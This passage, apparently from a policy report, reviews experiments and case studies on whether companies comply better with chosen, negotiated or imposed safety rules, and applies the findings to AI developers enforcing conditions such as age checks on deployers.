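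The Belo case shows that review by Anthropic's staff does not always prevent a wrongful suspension. To estimate how often such errors occur, researchers would need the number of business accounts each developer suspended, how many appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how long they took. Separate figures for large and small customers would also show whether companies like Belo routinely wait longer than companies like Cursor.

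## Controlled experiments on chosen and imposed rules

Companies that help write a safety rule differ from other companies in many ways, including size, budget and how much they already care about safety. Any of these differences could explain why they comply more or less often. In a controlled experiment, researchers can randomly select some groups to choose a rule, impose the same rule on the others, and compare how many people obey it. Because the selection is random, the other differences between groups should average out.

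Most of the experiments below took place in laboratories, with people playing for small sums of money. One took place in Vietnam, with 1,200 companies and a real safety regulation.

### Why researchers overrule some votes

Assigning people to groups at random doesn't fully solve the problem, because the groups then decide whether to adopt the rule. Suppose half the students in an experiment always obey rules and vote for them, while the other half never do either. By chance, some groups will contain more of the obedient students, and those groups will vote the rule in. If obedient students make up 75% of the students in the groups that adopt the rule, compliance will be 75% there, compared with 50% in the groups where researchers impose it. Voting will appear to have raised compliance by 25 percentage points, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

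Researchers can avoid this error by having every group vote and then using a computer to choose at random which groups' votes to count. Among the groups whose votes aren't counted, the computer imposes the rule on some at random. Researchers can then compare people who voted for the rule and got it because their group chose it with people who voted for it and got it because the computer imposed it. In the invented example, all of these people would obey, which would correctly show that voting had no effect.

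### Penalties too small to deter

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) tested whether people obey a rule with a weak penalty if they voted for it. They did not overrule any votes. They varied the size of the penalty and found that it mattered a great deal.

The participants were 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, divided into groups of three. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a shared account. Every point in the account gave each member half a point, so a contributed point was worth 1.5 points to the group but only half a point to the student who contributed it. If all three contributed everything, each ended up with 30 points. But whatever the others did, a student ended up with 10 more points by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

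The rule required students to contribute all 20 points. The mild penalty for giving less was 4 points and the severe one was 14. Breaking the rule gained a student up to 10 points, so only the severe penalty made it unprofitable. Tyran and Feld imposed the penalties on 42 students and let the other 60 vote on them. Everyone decided anonymously and learned the results only at the end, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

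| Penalty | Average contribution when imposed | When the group voted for it | When the group voted it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| Mild | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The mild penalty had so small an effect when the researchers imposed it that the effect could be due to chance. When a group had voted for the same penalty, its members contributed 64% of their points, and 58% of them obeyed the rule in full, compared with 36% under the imposed penalty. The severe penalty worked almost perfectly whether the group or the researchers chose it. The journal version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (2006), has the same main result for mild penalties.

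Votes for the mild penalty seem to have worked as a kind of promise to contribute. Students expected the other two members to contribute about 25% of their points if neither had voted for the penalty, and about 95% if both had. Students who expected more from others also contributed more.

In the groups that adopted the mild penalty, students who voted against it contributed 68% of their points and those who voted for it contributed 62%, so the higher contributions didn't come from generous people voting yes. But these groups, unlike the others, also knew that at least two of their three members wanted the rule. The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the rule from the effect of that knowledge.

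The table also doesn't show that some people reject a penalty when given the choice. Groups containing 40% of the students voted down the mild penalty, and groups containing 25% voted down the severe one. Averaged over all the students who voted, contributions were about 47% when the vote was on the mild penalty, compared with 38% when the researchers imposed it. They were about 76% when the vote was on the severe penalty, compared with 93% when it was imposed. Holding a vote on a penalty that already worked therefore lowered contributions. A developer takes the same risk if it negotiates its rules with deployers, but not if it only consults them.

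### A prisoner's dilemma with overruled votes

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, used random overruling in an experiment with 276 undergraduates at Brown University. The students played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, each round with a randomly chosen member of their group. They earned about $25 on average for a little over half an hour.

Suppose Ana and Ben play one round together. If both cooperate, each gets 50 points, worth a dollar. If both defect, each gets 40. If only Ana defects, she gets 60 and Ben gets 10. Ana gains by defecting whatever Ben does, since she gets 60 instead of 50 if he cooperates and 40 instead of 10 if he defects. Most students worked this out. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

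The students then voted on a 12-point fine for anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. With the fine, Ana would get 48 points for defecting against a cooperative Ben, so cooperating for 50 would be better. But if Ben defected, cooperating would still leave her with 10 points instead of 40. She could expect to gain by cooperating only if she were at least about 94% sure that Ben would cooperate too. The fine was therefore useful only to students who trusted each other to respond to it, and 47% voted against it.

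The computer counted the votes of some groups and overruled the others. It told the students whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided the matter, but not how many people had voted each way. These were the cooperation rates in the next round among students who faced the fine:

| How the student had voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% of 55 students | 58% of 33 students |
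| Against the fine | 41% of 17 students | 42% of 31 students |
| All | 72% of 72 students | 50% of 64 students |

The 22-point gap in the bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing, because supporters of the fine made up 76% of the students in the first column and only 52% in the second. If supporters had made up 53% of each column, as they did in the whole experiment, cooperation would have been about 63% under the chosen fine and 50% under the imposed one, a gap of 13 points. All of that gap comes from students who had voted for the fine, because those who had voted against it behaved the same way in that round whether it was chosen or imposed.

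Dal Bó and colleagues calculate the effect slightly differently, using the mix of voters in groups that chose the fine and subtracting the level of cooperation without a fine. By their method, an imposed fine raised cooperation by 36 points and a chosen fine raised it by 50, or about 40% more. Most of the 50-point increase therefore came from the fine itself, and choosing it added the other 14 points.

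Among students who had voted for the fine, the estimated gap stayed between 20 and 32 points for all ten remaining rounds, though in three rounds it was too uncertain to rule out chance even by a lenient standard. Students who had voted against the fine also began to cooperate more under a chosen fine, but only for a few rounds, and partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

A second test compared groups whose votes had tied, so luck alone decided whether they got the fine and whether the group or the computer seemed to have chosen it. Groups that seemed to have chosen the fine cooperated 52% of the time, compared with 44% for groups on which the computer had imposed it. Only 11 tied groups faced the fine, so chance could easily explain this difference.

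Students whose group chose the fine could also infer that other members probably wanted it. To check whether this explained the result, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions in 2009 with 148 students, mostly with imposed fines, and told them whether at least two group members had voted in favour. Among supporters who learned that at least two had, 62.5% cooperated, compared with 82% under a chosen fine. Knowledge of the votes would account for about a fifth of the effect. This is good evidence that choosing matters in itself, although the sessions compared were more than two years apart.

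Every student with an imposed fine had voted and then seen the computer ignore their vote. Some of the gap could come from annoyance at being ignored, although supporters of the fine still got what they wanted. Developers don't usually ask customers to vote before imposing a condition, so the benefit of choosing a rule over having one imposed may be smaller for those customers than in the experiment.

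### Later experiments with weaker or opposite results

*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, 2017) also tested a rule with a penalty too weak to deter violations. People contributed more when their group had voted for the rule than when it had rejected it. But taking part in the vote did not directly explain the difference after Gallier accounted for the kind of people who vote yes and for what people learned about each other from the vote.

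The overall result combined two effects that cancelled each other out, one among people whose own vote the majority had overruled and one among everyone else. Gallier's findings suggest that people are more willing to follow a rule they dislike if a majority of their group chose it. Dal Bó and colleagues found the main benefit among the rule's supporters, so the two studies differ on who responds to a vote. The difference would matter for a code drafted by an industry association, because the companies most likely to break it are probably the ones that opposed it.

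*The Democracy Effect* describes a different way to remove the influence of who votes yes, by weighting each type of voter according to its share of all participants, as in the 13-point calculation above. Applying this method to the data of Dal Bó and colleagues confirmed that choosing the fine raised cooperation. But there was no such effect in a second experiment, in which people did real work and their pay did not depend on how hard anyone else worked.

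This suggests that choosing a rule may help mainly when people need to rely on each other. Companies rely on each other to some extent when they add age checks. If the homework company adds one and its competitors don't, impatient families may switch to the competitors, so the company has more reason to keep its check if it expects competitors to keep theirs. Companies rely on each other less for human review, because customers rarely see it and are unlikely to leave over it. A shared decision might therefore do more for age checks than for human review, though neither experiment tested this.

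Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, found the opposite effect in China. They ran a similar contribution game with students and workers, who cooperated most when someone else imposed the rule. The higher cooperation came from the people who placed more value on accepting authority. Vollan and colleagues conclude that a way of making rules works best when it fits people's values and the norms of their society.

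The Chinese result makes it risky to assume that everyone resents an imposed rule. Many deployers may accept that a model's owner can set conditions for its use, just as a landlord can forbid smoking. Those deployers might comply no better with a negotiated rule than with an imposed one.

### Asking Vietnamese factories about a draft rule

In *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig tested participation on real companies. In 2014, Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. The ministry estimated that fewer than 10% of firms were complying with worker safety rules, according to *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research organisation that helped fund the study.

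The researchers worked with a government-affiliated chamber of commerce, whose representatives visited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi. They assigned the firms at random to three kinds of visit:

- A comparison group of 388 firms watched a video about the chamber's work with businesses.
- An information group of 295 firms received the draft and watched a video explaining 11 clauses that were likely to cost them time or money.
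- A consultation group of 517 firms received the same information and also answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause.

These firms had no veto, and only 28% of the consultation group made comments specific enough for the ministry to use. Firms' comments led directly to three changes. Some revisions made the rule easier to follow, such as reducing the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15. But the revised rule applied to all three groups, so its being easier can't explain differences between them.

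About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber sent safety experts to offer free advice and score how well each factory met the clauses. The experts did not know what the study was testing. They interviewed 830 firms, but 38% of those firms would not let them onto the factory floor.

Firms in the consultation group were about nine percentage points more likely to let the experts in than firms in the comparison group. Giving firms information alone had no such effect. Malesky and Taussig had not listed access as a measure of compliance in their original plan, which weakens the finding somewhat, because researchers who choose a measure afterwards can pick one that happens to show a result. But access is better evidence than a survey answer, because letting a government-linked expert inspect a factory is a real decision that could harm the firm.

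The effect on safety is less certain. Counting every firm that refused entry as meeting none of the clauses, Malesky and Taussig found that the consultation group met 40% of the clauses that applied to it, the comparison group 36% and the information group 35%. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, they estimate that consultation raised compliance by 5.5 percentage points.

That gain could come entirely from more firms letting the experts in. Inspected factories met 61% of the clauses on average. If consultation persuaded an extra 9.3% of firms to allow an inspection, and their factories were no safer than before, the average score would still rise by 5.7 points, because those firms would score 61% instead of zero.

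How much compliance improved therefore depends on conditions inside the factories that refused entry. Malesky and Taussig repeated their calculation with different assumptions about those conditions. The benefit stayed statistically significant as long as the firms that refused met no more than 32% of the clauses on average, and disappeared at about 60%. They think these firms probably had something to hide, which is plausible, but some may have had safe factories and refused because they distrusted the inspectors. Firms that refused were more likely to believe that officials use regulations to extract bribes (50%, against 43% of those that agreed).

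Two further checks give some support for a real improvement in safety. The estimated gain was about 6 points among 207 firms in districts where almost every firm let the experts in, and about 5 points among 162 inspected factories that closely resembled each other. Both samples were small, however, and neither result was statistically significant.

The study gives clearer evidence about why consultation might work. By the second visit, 45% of the information group had heard of the draft rule, compared with 20% of the comparison group, yet it complied no better than the comparison group, so knowing about a rule apparently did little by itself. Being consulted seems to have changed firms' opinion of the officials behind the rule. The share of the consultation group that thought officials understood businesses like theirs rose from 50% to 73%, while among the other firms it rose from 52% to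 69%.

The invitation to comment mattered more than influence over the rule's text. Most firms in the consultation group offered nothing the ministry could use, and the estimated effects grew when Malesky and Taussig removed the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other two groups. J-PAL's summary nonetheless attributes the improvement to firms that "actively participate" in law-making.

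This is encouraging for developers, because they can ask customers for their views with little effort and without weakening any rules. But the Vietnamese firms went through the process only once, and companies that comment every year without ever seeing a change may stop believing that anyone reads their comments.

The chamber also visited each firm, and met its chief executive 64% of the time. Rorie and colleagues found that fair treatment affected managers' compliance only when the managers dealt directly with regulators, so an online comment form might achieve much less than these visits. Small and medium-sized firms responded most strongly, perhaps because the government seldom asked for their opinion. The homework company is in a similar position with its developer.

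### How far the results apply to AI deployers

In the St. Gallen experiment, everyone who broke the rule received the penalty. If the researchers had caught only 15% of violators, the severe penalty would have averaged 2.1 points per violator, about half the mild penalty. Voting helped most when the penalty was mild, and many rules for deployers probably work like the mild penalty, because a developer can close an account but often can't detect the violation.

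Participation may therefore be most useful for safeguards that are hard to check, such as careful human review. An outsider can test an age check in minutes, so a developer may get better results by imposing one and testing for it. With a 14-point penalty and a 10-point gain from cheating, the researchers would have needed to catch about 71% of violators to make obeying the better choice, and a developer might reach that rate for age checks.

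The laboratory rules also benefited the students who obeyed them, because each student earned more if everyone in the group cooperated. Even so, nearly half the Brown students voted against a fine that could have made them richer. Many AI safeguards cost the deployer money and protect someone else who has no vote, such as a distressed child. Deployers would probably vote down a costly safeguard more often than the students voted down the fine, unless it also protected them from lawsuits or competitors. The Vietnamese rule is a closer comparison, because factory owners paid for measures that protected their workers.

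Members of these laboratory groups also had equal votes, whereas deployers have unequal bargaining power. One student in a group of three can often decide the result, which is almost never possible for one company among twenty thousand. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend from small groups to whole states or nations.

A student who votes for a rule also decides whether to obey it, but in a company different people may make those decisions. A lawyer may negotiate an age check, an engineer may build it and a sales manager may later ask for its removal. Any sense of commitment would have to carry over from one person to the next. The Vietnamese factories still behaved differently about a year after the first visit, which suggests that some effect can last inside an organisation.

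In all these studies, the researchers gave people the same rule whether or not they had a say, to isolate the effect of having a say. In real negotiations, the rule itself changes. These experiments can therefore show that people comply better with a rule they chose, but not whether deployers would choose a rule that protects anybody.

A model developer could repeat the Vietnamese experiment with its own customers. It could send every new customer that builds products for children the same draft rule on age checks, and ask a random half for comments. Testers could try to sign up to every app as a ten-year-old would. This would avoid the original experiment's main weakness, because companies couldn't refuse entry to testers when anyone can open their sign-up page. If 40% of the apps had working age checks without consultation, the developer would need about 1,300 companies in each group to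 have a good chance of detecting a 5.5-percentage-point improvement. It could also tell a random half of each group to expect regular tests, which would show whether consulting customers or checking on them did more to keep the age checks working.

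## Studies of enforcement and negotiated safety rules in other industries

Since 1983, US agencies have negotiated safety rules with the companies that must follow them, and environmental inspectors have long had to choose between helping and punishing firms that break the law. These rules cost companies real money. But nobody randomly assigned firms to negotiated rules or to inspectors who helped them, so it is harder to identify causes here than in the experiments.

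### How US agencies negotiate a rule

A US agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it for comment and then issues a final version. In negotiated rule-making, the agency first sets up a committee of representatives from the companies, campaign groups and other bodies the rule will affect. The committee, which normally has no more than 25 members, tries to agree on the draft. The Federal Aviation Administration was the first agency to use this method, for rules on airline pilots' flying and rest hours, and Congress gave it a clear legal basis in 1990.

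Committee members must agree unanimously unless they choose a different standard, so any member can usually block the draft, but they can't block the final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) explains that the agency may change or drop the agreed text, and that groups on the committee may later oppose the rule they helped to write. The method therefore falls somewhere between consultation and joint negotiation.

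Federal agencies rarely use negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted 35 completed negotiated rules by the end of 1996, less than 0.1% of all the rules that federal agencies had issued since 1983. They probably weren't typical, because before starting a negotiation an agency has to consider whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether a committee is reasonably likely to agree. This should keep out many of the worst disputes.

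Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, argue that negotiation is most valuable when the right parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions. A rule for AI deployers might not meet those conditions. A negotiating committee of 25 would have room for every leading model developer, but for only a handful of the thousands of companies that build on their models.

### Time and lawsuits

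Negotiated rule-making appears to have saved little or no time at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although its supporters expected it to. An early study found that four negotiated rules took an average of 2.1 years, compared with 3.0 years for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese then looked at all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had completed and found that they took 2.8 years on average, which reduced the saving to about three months. Including three other negotiated rules that were still unfinished eliminated the saving.

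A single rule can noticeably change an average based on only twelve. One of the twelve, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one of the parties left the talks. Without that rule, the average drops to 2.4 years.

Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, thought Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Harter calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%. A 1999 study that the Congressional Research Service cites found no discernible effect on the time between the proposed and final rules. Negotiation may save some time, but probably not reliably.

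Supporters also expected fewer lawsuits, since companies seemed unlikely to challenge a rule they had agreed to. Yet opponents challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with 26% of EPA rules in general and 35% of major rules. This is weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits, because even if each of the twelve had only a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. Harter also pointed out that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed, so the EPA's later changes may have provoked some of the lawsuits.

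The EPA's rule on cleaner petrol shows that a negotiated agreement can fail to prevent disputes. Oil companies, car makers and environmental groups had agreed on its outline. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco went to court because the EPA planned to publish data about individual refiners that they wanted kept confidential. An association of tank-truck companies also sued. The rule made its members liable for certain violations, and nobody on the negotiating committee had represented them.

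Like the tank-truck companies, the homework company would probably be bound by an agreement between larger firms. But it would be less likely to sue, because it couldn't afford to, and might ignore the rule instead. Freeman and Langbein (2000) point out more generally in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that companies can also resist a rule by delaying or by complying only in part. A low rate of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of compliance.

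### Participants' views and costs

The best evidence on how participants see negotiated rules comes from interviews by Laura Langbein and Neil Kerwin. They first interviewed just over 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations, then asked the same questions of about 50 people involved in six conventional EPA rules. They chose the conventional rules to resemble the negotiated ones in date, subject and complexity. They asked each person only about the rule he or she had worked on, so nobody had to say which method was better.

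| | Negotiated rules | Conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Said the EPA had encouraged them to take part | 65% | 33% |
| Gained technical knowledge or a better grasp of the issue or of others' positions | 62% | 17% |
| Learned nothing new | 0% | Nearly 20% |
| Thought some party had too much influence | 48% | 44% |

People who had negotiated a rule were also more satisfied with it, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person thought the rule benefited their organisation. Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and recommend that agencies negotiate more often.

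Freeman and Langbein use "legitimacy" to mean that a rule is acceptable to the people who helped develop it, so the tank-truck companies' opinion of the petrol rule wouldn't count. They acknowledge this limit and say they knew of no study that had compared the views of insiders and outsiders.

The sample probably also makes negotiation look better than it is. Coglianese notes that seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded and that only six of the first 101 interviewees came from the one that failed. The researchers had dropped the farmworker negotiation, one of the most bitter, because they had trouble finding its participants. They also interviewed EPA staff, who tended to rate the process highly, about negotiated rules but not about conventional ones. They adjusted for each person's affiliation, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of that difference.

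Negotiation was harder on small organisations. On average, big businesses spent $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260. Environmental groups said they had used half their available resources, compared with 26% for participants overall. Each group of interviewees was small, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction.

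Small participants didn't necessarily gain much influence for the money they spent. A third of small-business representatives thought they had little or no effect on the draft, compared with 8% of other business representatives. Freeman and Langbein found the same gap for conventional rules, so negotiation doesn't seem to have caused it. But participants in negotiations spent nearly twice the share of their available resources that participants in conventional rule-making spent. Some poorer groups would have preferred the conventional process and joined the talks only because they feared that staying away would hurt their interests.

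A model developer that invited the homework company to months of meetings could create the same problem for it, unless the developer paid small companies for their time. About 13% of the participants in the EPA's negotiations said they had received money from the agency.

None of these studies measured whether companies obeyed negotiated rules more often. Freeman and Langbein wrote in 2000 that nobody had produced data on the question. In 2006, the Congressional Research Service listed higher compliance among the benefits advocates claimed for negotiation, but the studies it described had looked at time, lawsuits and participants' opinions.

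The nearest thing to evidence on compliance is that people who had negotiated a rule were more likely to think others would be able to comply with it. This is only a prediction by people who had just helped write the rule, but it could still matter, because the students in St. Gallen contributed more when they expected others to contribute.

### Cooperative and coercive regulators at chemical plants

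A regulator can enforce a rule in different ways, whoever wrote it. A coercive regulator punishes violations firmly so that complying is cheaper for firms than breaking the rule. A cooperative regulator advises firms, considers their circumstances and lets them fix problems before punishing them. Responsive regulation uses the two approaches in sequence, and in practice most agencies mix them.

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. Cooperative Enforcement*, studied how these two styles of enforcement affected American chemical plants that discharge wastewater under the Clean Water Act. Each plant has a permit that limits what it may release into rivers and other surface water. The researchers identified 1,003 such plants and surveyed them in 2002 and 2003, and 267 completed the survey. The main analysis used the 215 plants that gave all the necessary information.

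The survey measured each plant's relationship with its regulators in seven ways, and a plant scored one point for every cooperative answer.

| Answer that Earnhart and Glicksman counted as cooperative | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| The relationship is generally cooperative, not coercive | 97% |
| The regulator always treats the plant fairly | 81% |
| The plant usually deals with the same official | 58% |
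| The plant has not asked the official's supervisor to help settle a disagreement | 79% |
| The plant has not asked an elected politician for help | 95% |
| The plant usually deals with state and not federal regulators | 99% |
| The plant would always be likely to let inspectors in unannounced | 90% |

The outcome was how often a plant audited its own compliance with its wastewater limits. The typical plant did this once a year, about 14% of plants never did, and a few did so every week. Each extra point for cooperation was associated with about 25% more audits, so a plant with seven points would carry out roughly 55% more than an otherwise similar plant with five.

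An audit doesn't guarantee compliance, because a plant can find a leak and not fix it. But Earnhart and another economist, Donna Harrington, found that plants with more audits complied better with their discharge limits. The case for cooperation depends on two separate findings, that cooperation leads to audits and that audits lead to compliance.

The survey also included hardly any coercive relationships. Only five of the 215 plants scored three points or fewer, and none scored zero or one. The study mostly compares very cooperative relationships with fairly cooperative ones, so it can't show what would happen if a regulator became very tough. Plants on bad terms with their regulators may also have been less willing to respond, although the response rate of 27% was normal for a business survey.

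Plants that had received more federal inspections in the previous year did fewer audits. Earnhart and Glicksman suggest that federal inspectors may be more coercive and discourage plants from auditing. But the 215 plants had only about nine federal inspections a year in total, and the EPA may have sent inspectors to plants it already considered badly run.

But a second paper, Earnhart and Glicksman's *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (2015), found that cooperation was associated with more audits only where monitoring and enforcement were fairly light. Where they were strong, cooperation appeared to be associated with fewer audits. Plants that reported completely fair treatment also audited less often, which doesn't fit well with the theory that fairness makes firms more conscientious.

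If the same pattern holds for AI products, a good working relationship would help most with safeguards that are hard to check, such as human review. It may add little, or even do harm, for age checks, which developers can easily test. The St. Gallen experiment suggested a similar pattern for voting on rules.

### Evidence for a tougher approach

Most of the older research that Earnhart and Glicksman summarise supports coercion. Harrison (1995) found that pulp and paper mills in Canada, where regulators mainly cooperated with them, complied with water pollution rules significantly less often than mills in the United States, where regulators were tougher. Burby (1995) studied American states' programmes for keeping soil from building sites and other urban land out of rivers, and concluded that the best ones tended to be highly coercive.

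Andreen (2007) found that compliance among large dischargers under the Clean Water Act stayed level during a period when many states moved towards cooperative enforcement. Compliance didn't improve as supporters of cooperation had hoped, but they can still argue that a gentler approach that works equally well might be worth having if it costs less.

In 1998 the law professor Clifford Rechtschaffen, who defends deterrence as the basis of environmental enforcement, called the claim that cooperation works better "largely untested", which was true at the time. The Clean Water Act survey has since added some support for cooperation, but unlike Harrison's study, it measured audits rather than compliance.

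The best approach may also depend on how a rule is written. Burby and Paterson (1993) found that cooperation helped much more with performance standards, which set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it, than with standards that specify a design. This is probably because a firm choosing its own method has more use for advice. OpenAI's requirement that customers keep minors safe is close to a performance standard, and the homework company might well want help meeting it. The company would need much less advice if the rule required it to use one of five approved age checks.

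A small deployer may also have no regular contact at its developer to give it advice, whereas most of the chemical plants usually dealt with one official. Without such contact, fair treatment may achieve little, as the survey of managers by Rorie and colleagues suggested.

### Why cooperation can look better than it is

The biggest problem in comparing enforcement styles is that regulators don't choose a style at random. They are friendlier to firms that already try to comply and tougher on firms that have lied to them or broken the rules before, so a firm's compliance can lead the regulator to cooperate with it.

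In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, 60 are careful and comply 90% of the time, while 40 are careless and comply 40% of the time. The regulator cooperates with 50 of the careful plants and 10 of the careless ones, and is tough on the rest. Even if the regulator's style has no effect on compliance, the rate will be 82% among the plants it cooperates with and 53% among the others.

A comparison of the two groups can favor cooperation even when only coercion improved compliance. If tough enforcement raised compliance among the careless plants from 40% to 60%, the coerced group as a whole would reach only 68%, and a researcher would still conclude that cooperation worked better.

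The Clean Water Act survey is open to this bias because several of its seven measures depend as much on the plant as on the regulator. A well-run plant has little to hide from an inspector who arrives unannounced and little reason to ask a politician for help. It probably also audits itself often, whatever its regulator does.

Earnhart and Glicksman tested for the problem using facts that should affect how regulators treat a plant without directly affecting its audits, such as how long ago the state had taken over the permit programme from the EPA. They found no sign that something else was driving both cooperation and audits. In their more reliable estimates, a plant's willingness to admit inspectors didn't predict audits by itself, so that measure can't explain the whole result. But a test on 215 plants with so little variation in their relationships could easily miss a moderate bias.

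Harrison's comparison avoids part of the problem, because all the mills in each country faced roughly the same style of enforcement, whether they were careful or careless. But Canada and the United States differ in many other ways, including the age of their mills and the details of their laws.

Developers' own records would have the same bias. If a developer assigns helpful account managers to customers with clean records and sends automated warnings to the others, the first group will later have fewer violations, whether or not the account managers prevent any.

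### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Western clothing companies then set up two programmes to inspect their suppliers' buildings and have them repaired.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a binding contract between clothing brands and trade unions. More than 200 companies joined, most of them European, including H&M and the owner of Zara. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had fewer than 30 members, mostly North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target. They made commitments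 to each other, but no union signed the agreement or could enforce it.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the agreement | Brands and unions | Brands |
| Factories in the first round of inspections, by late 2014 | About 1,100 | About 590 |
| Share of required repairs completed by late 2018 | About 90% | 93% |
| Factories cut off by late 2018 | Around 100 | Nearly 180 |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |

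The programmes worked in much the same way. Engineers inspected each factory against largely the same technical standard, the programmes published information about the repairs, and a factory that refused to make them lost its customers in that programme. The programmes also reported nearly the same repair rates. At first sight, this suggests that negotiating with unions made little difference to how many repairs factories completed.

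The figures can't settle the question, however, because brands chose which programme to join. Many American companies were wary of a contract that could expose them to legal claims, and they may have differed from European brands in how they chose suppliers or in the size of those suppliers. A few hundred factories also supplied members of both programmes, so a repair that the Accord had demanded could improve the Alliance's figures, and vice versa.

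Cutting off factories that are behind on repairs can also raise a programme's reported completion rate, if the programme stops counting them. Suppose a programme starts with 800 factories and cuts off 180 that have completed only half of their repairs. If the other 620 have completed 93% of theirs, the programme can report 93%, but the rate for all 800 is about 83%. Workers in the 180 factories may be no safer, because those factories can still sell to other buyers.

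The share of repairs completed also counts a missing exit sign the same as a weak column. Factories tend to put off expensive repairs, so the last 10% of repairs may account for much more than 10% of the danger.

The clearest difference between the programmes was that the unions could bring arbitration cases against brands in the Accord but not against those in the Alliance. In 2016, they brought two cases, claiming that the companies had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both ended in settlements, and one company agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The threat of arbitration may have affected other Accord members too, but the repair figures don't show how much.

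### What the factory owners had agreed to

The Accord and the Alliance both imposed conditions on factory owners, who had to make the repairs but had little part in either negotiation. The Accord's unions and brands negotiated with each other, and the Alliance's brands agreed among themselves. Owners then had to accept inspections and repairs or lose the brands as customers.

The Accord is therefore evidence that imposed conditions can work when someone inspects every site, publishes the findings and can impose a serious penalty. It isn't evidence that companies comply better with rules they have negotiated. Owners completed most of the repairs on both lists, even though many were expensive, but most owners missed their original deadlines. The Accord also required brands to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, for example through loans or better prices, which probably helped.

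Because the Accord left factory owners out, many resented the control it gave foreign companies over their factories. One owner whom the Accord had cut off went to court in Bangladesh, and the case led to an order that threatened to close the Accord's local office in late 2018. After a long dispute, a new body took over the Accord's work in 2020, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. Comparing repair rates before and after that change is a poor test of whether giving owners a say helped, because the easy repairs were done by 2020 and progress would probably have slowed under any board.

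The closest equivalent for AI would be a contract between model developers and groups that represent the people at risk, such as children's charities. The charities could take a developer to arbitration if it failed to enforce its rules on products for minors. Deployers would still have no say in the rules, but the developer would be accountable to a group other than its customers.

### Buyers and sellers as enforcers

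Clothing brands buy from the factories they police, so a brand that drops a factory has to find another supplier. That may take time and money, but the brand can go on selling clothes. A model developer sells to the deployers it polices, so it loses a customer's fees when it suspends one, which gives it less reason to enforce its rules. Brands also have a conflict of interest, because safer factories may charge more.

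Brands also had more leverage because they acted together. When the Accord cut off a factory, all its members had to stop buying there, so the owner lost more than 200 potential customers at once. A deployer suspended by one developer can move to another, as Belo planned to do.

Model developers could copy the Accord by agreeing to honour each other's suspensions for serious violations. This would make suspension a much stronger penalty, at least for deployers that can't switch to an open-weight model. Mistaken suspensions would also do much more harm, since a company in Belo's position would lose every major model at once. Competition authorities might object to rival developers jointly refusing to serve a customer. The agreement would be fair to small companies only if it included a fast, independent appeal.

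Inspection results stay valid longer for buildings than for AI products. A column that an engineer has approved will probably still be sound next month, but the homework company can remove its age check in an afternoon. A developer that copied the Accord's inspections would have to repeat them much more often, though each test would cost far less than sending an engineer to a factory.
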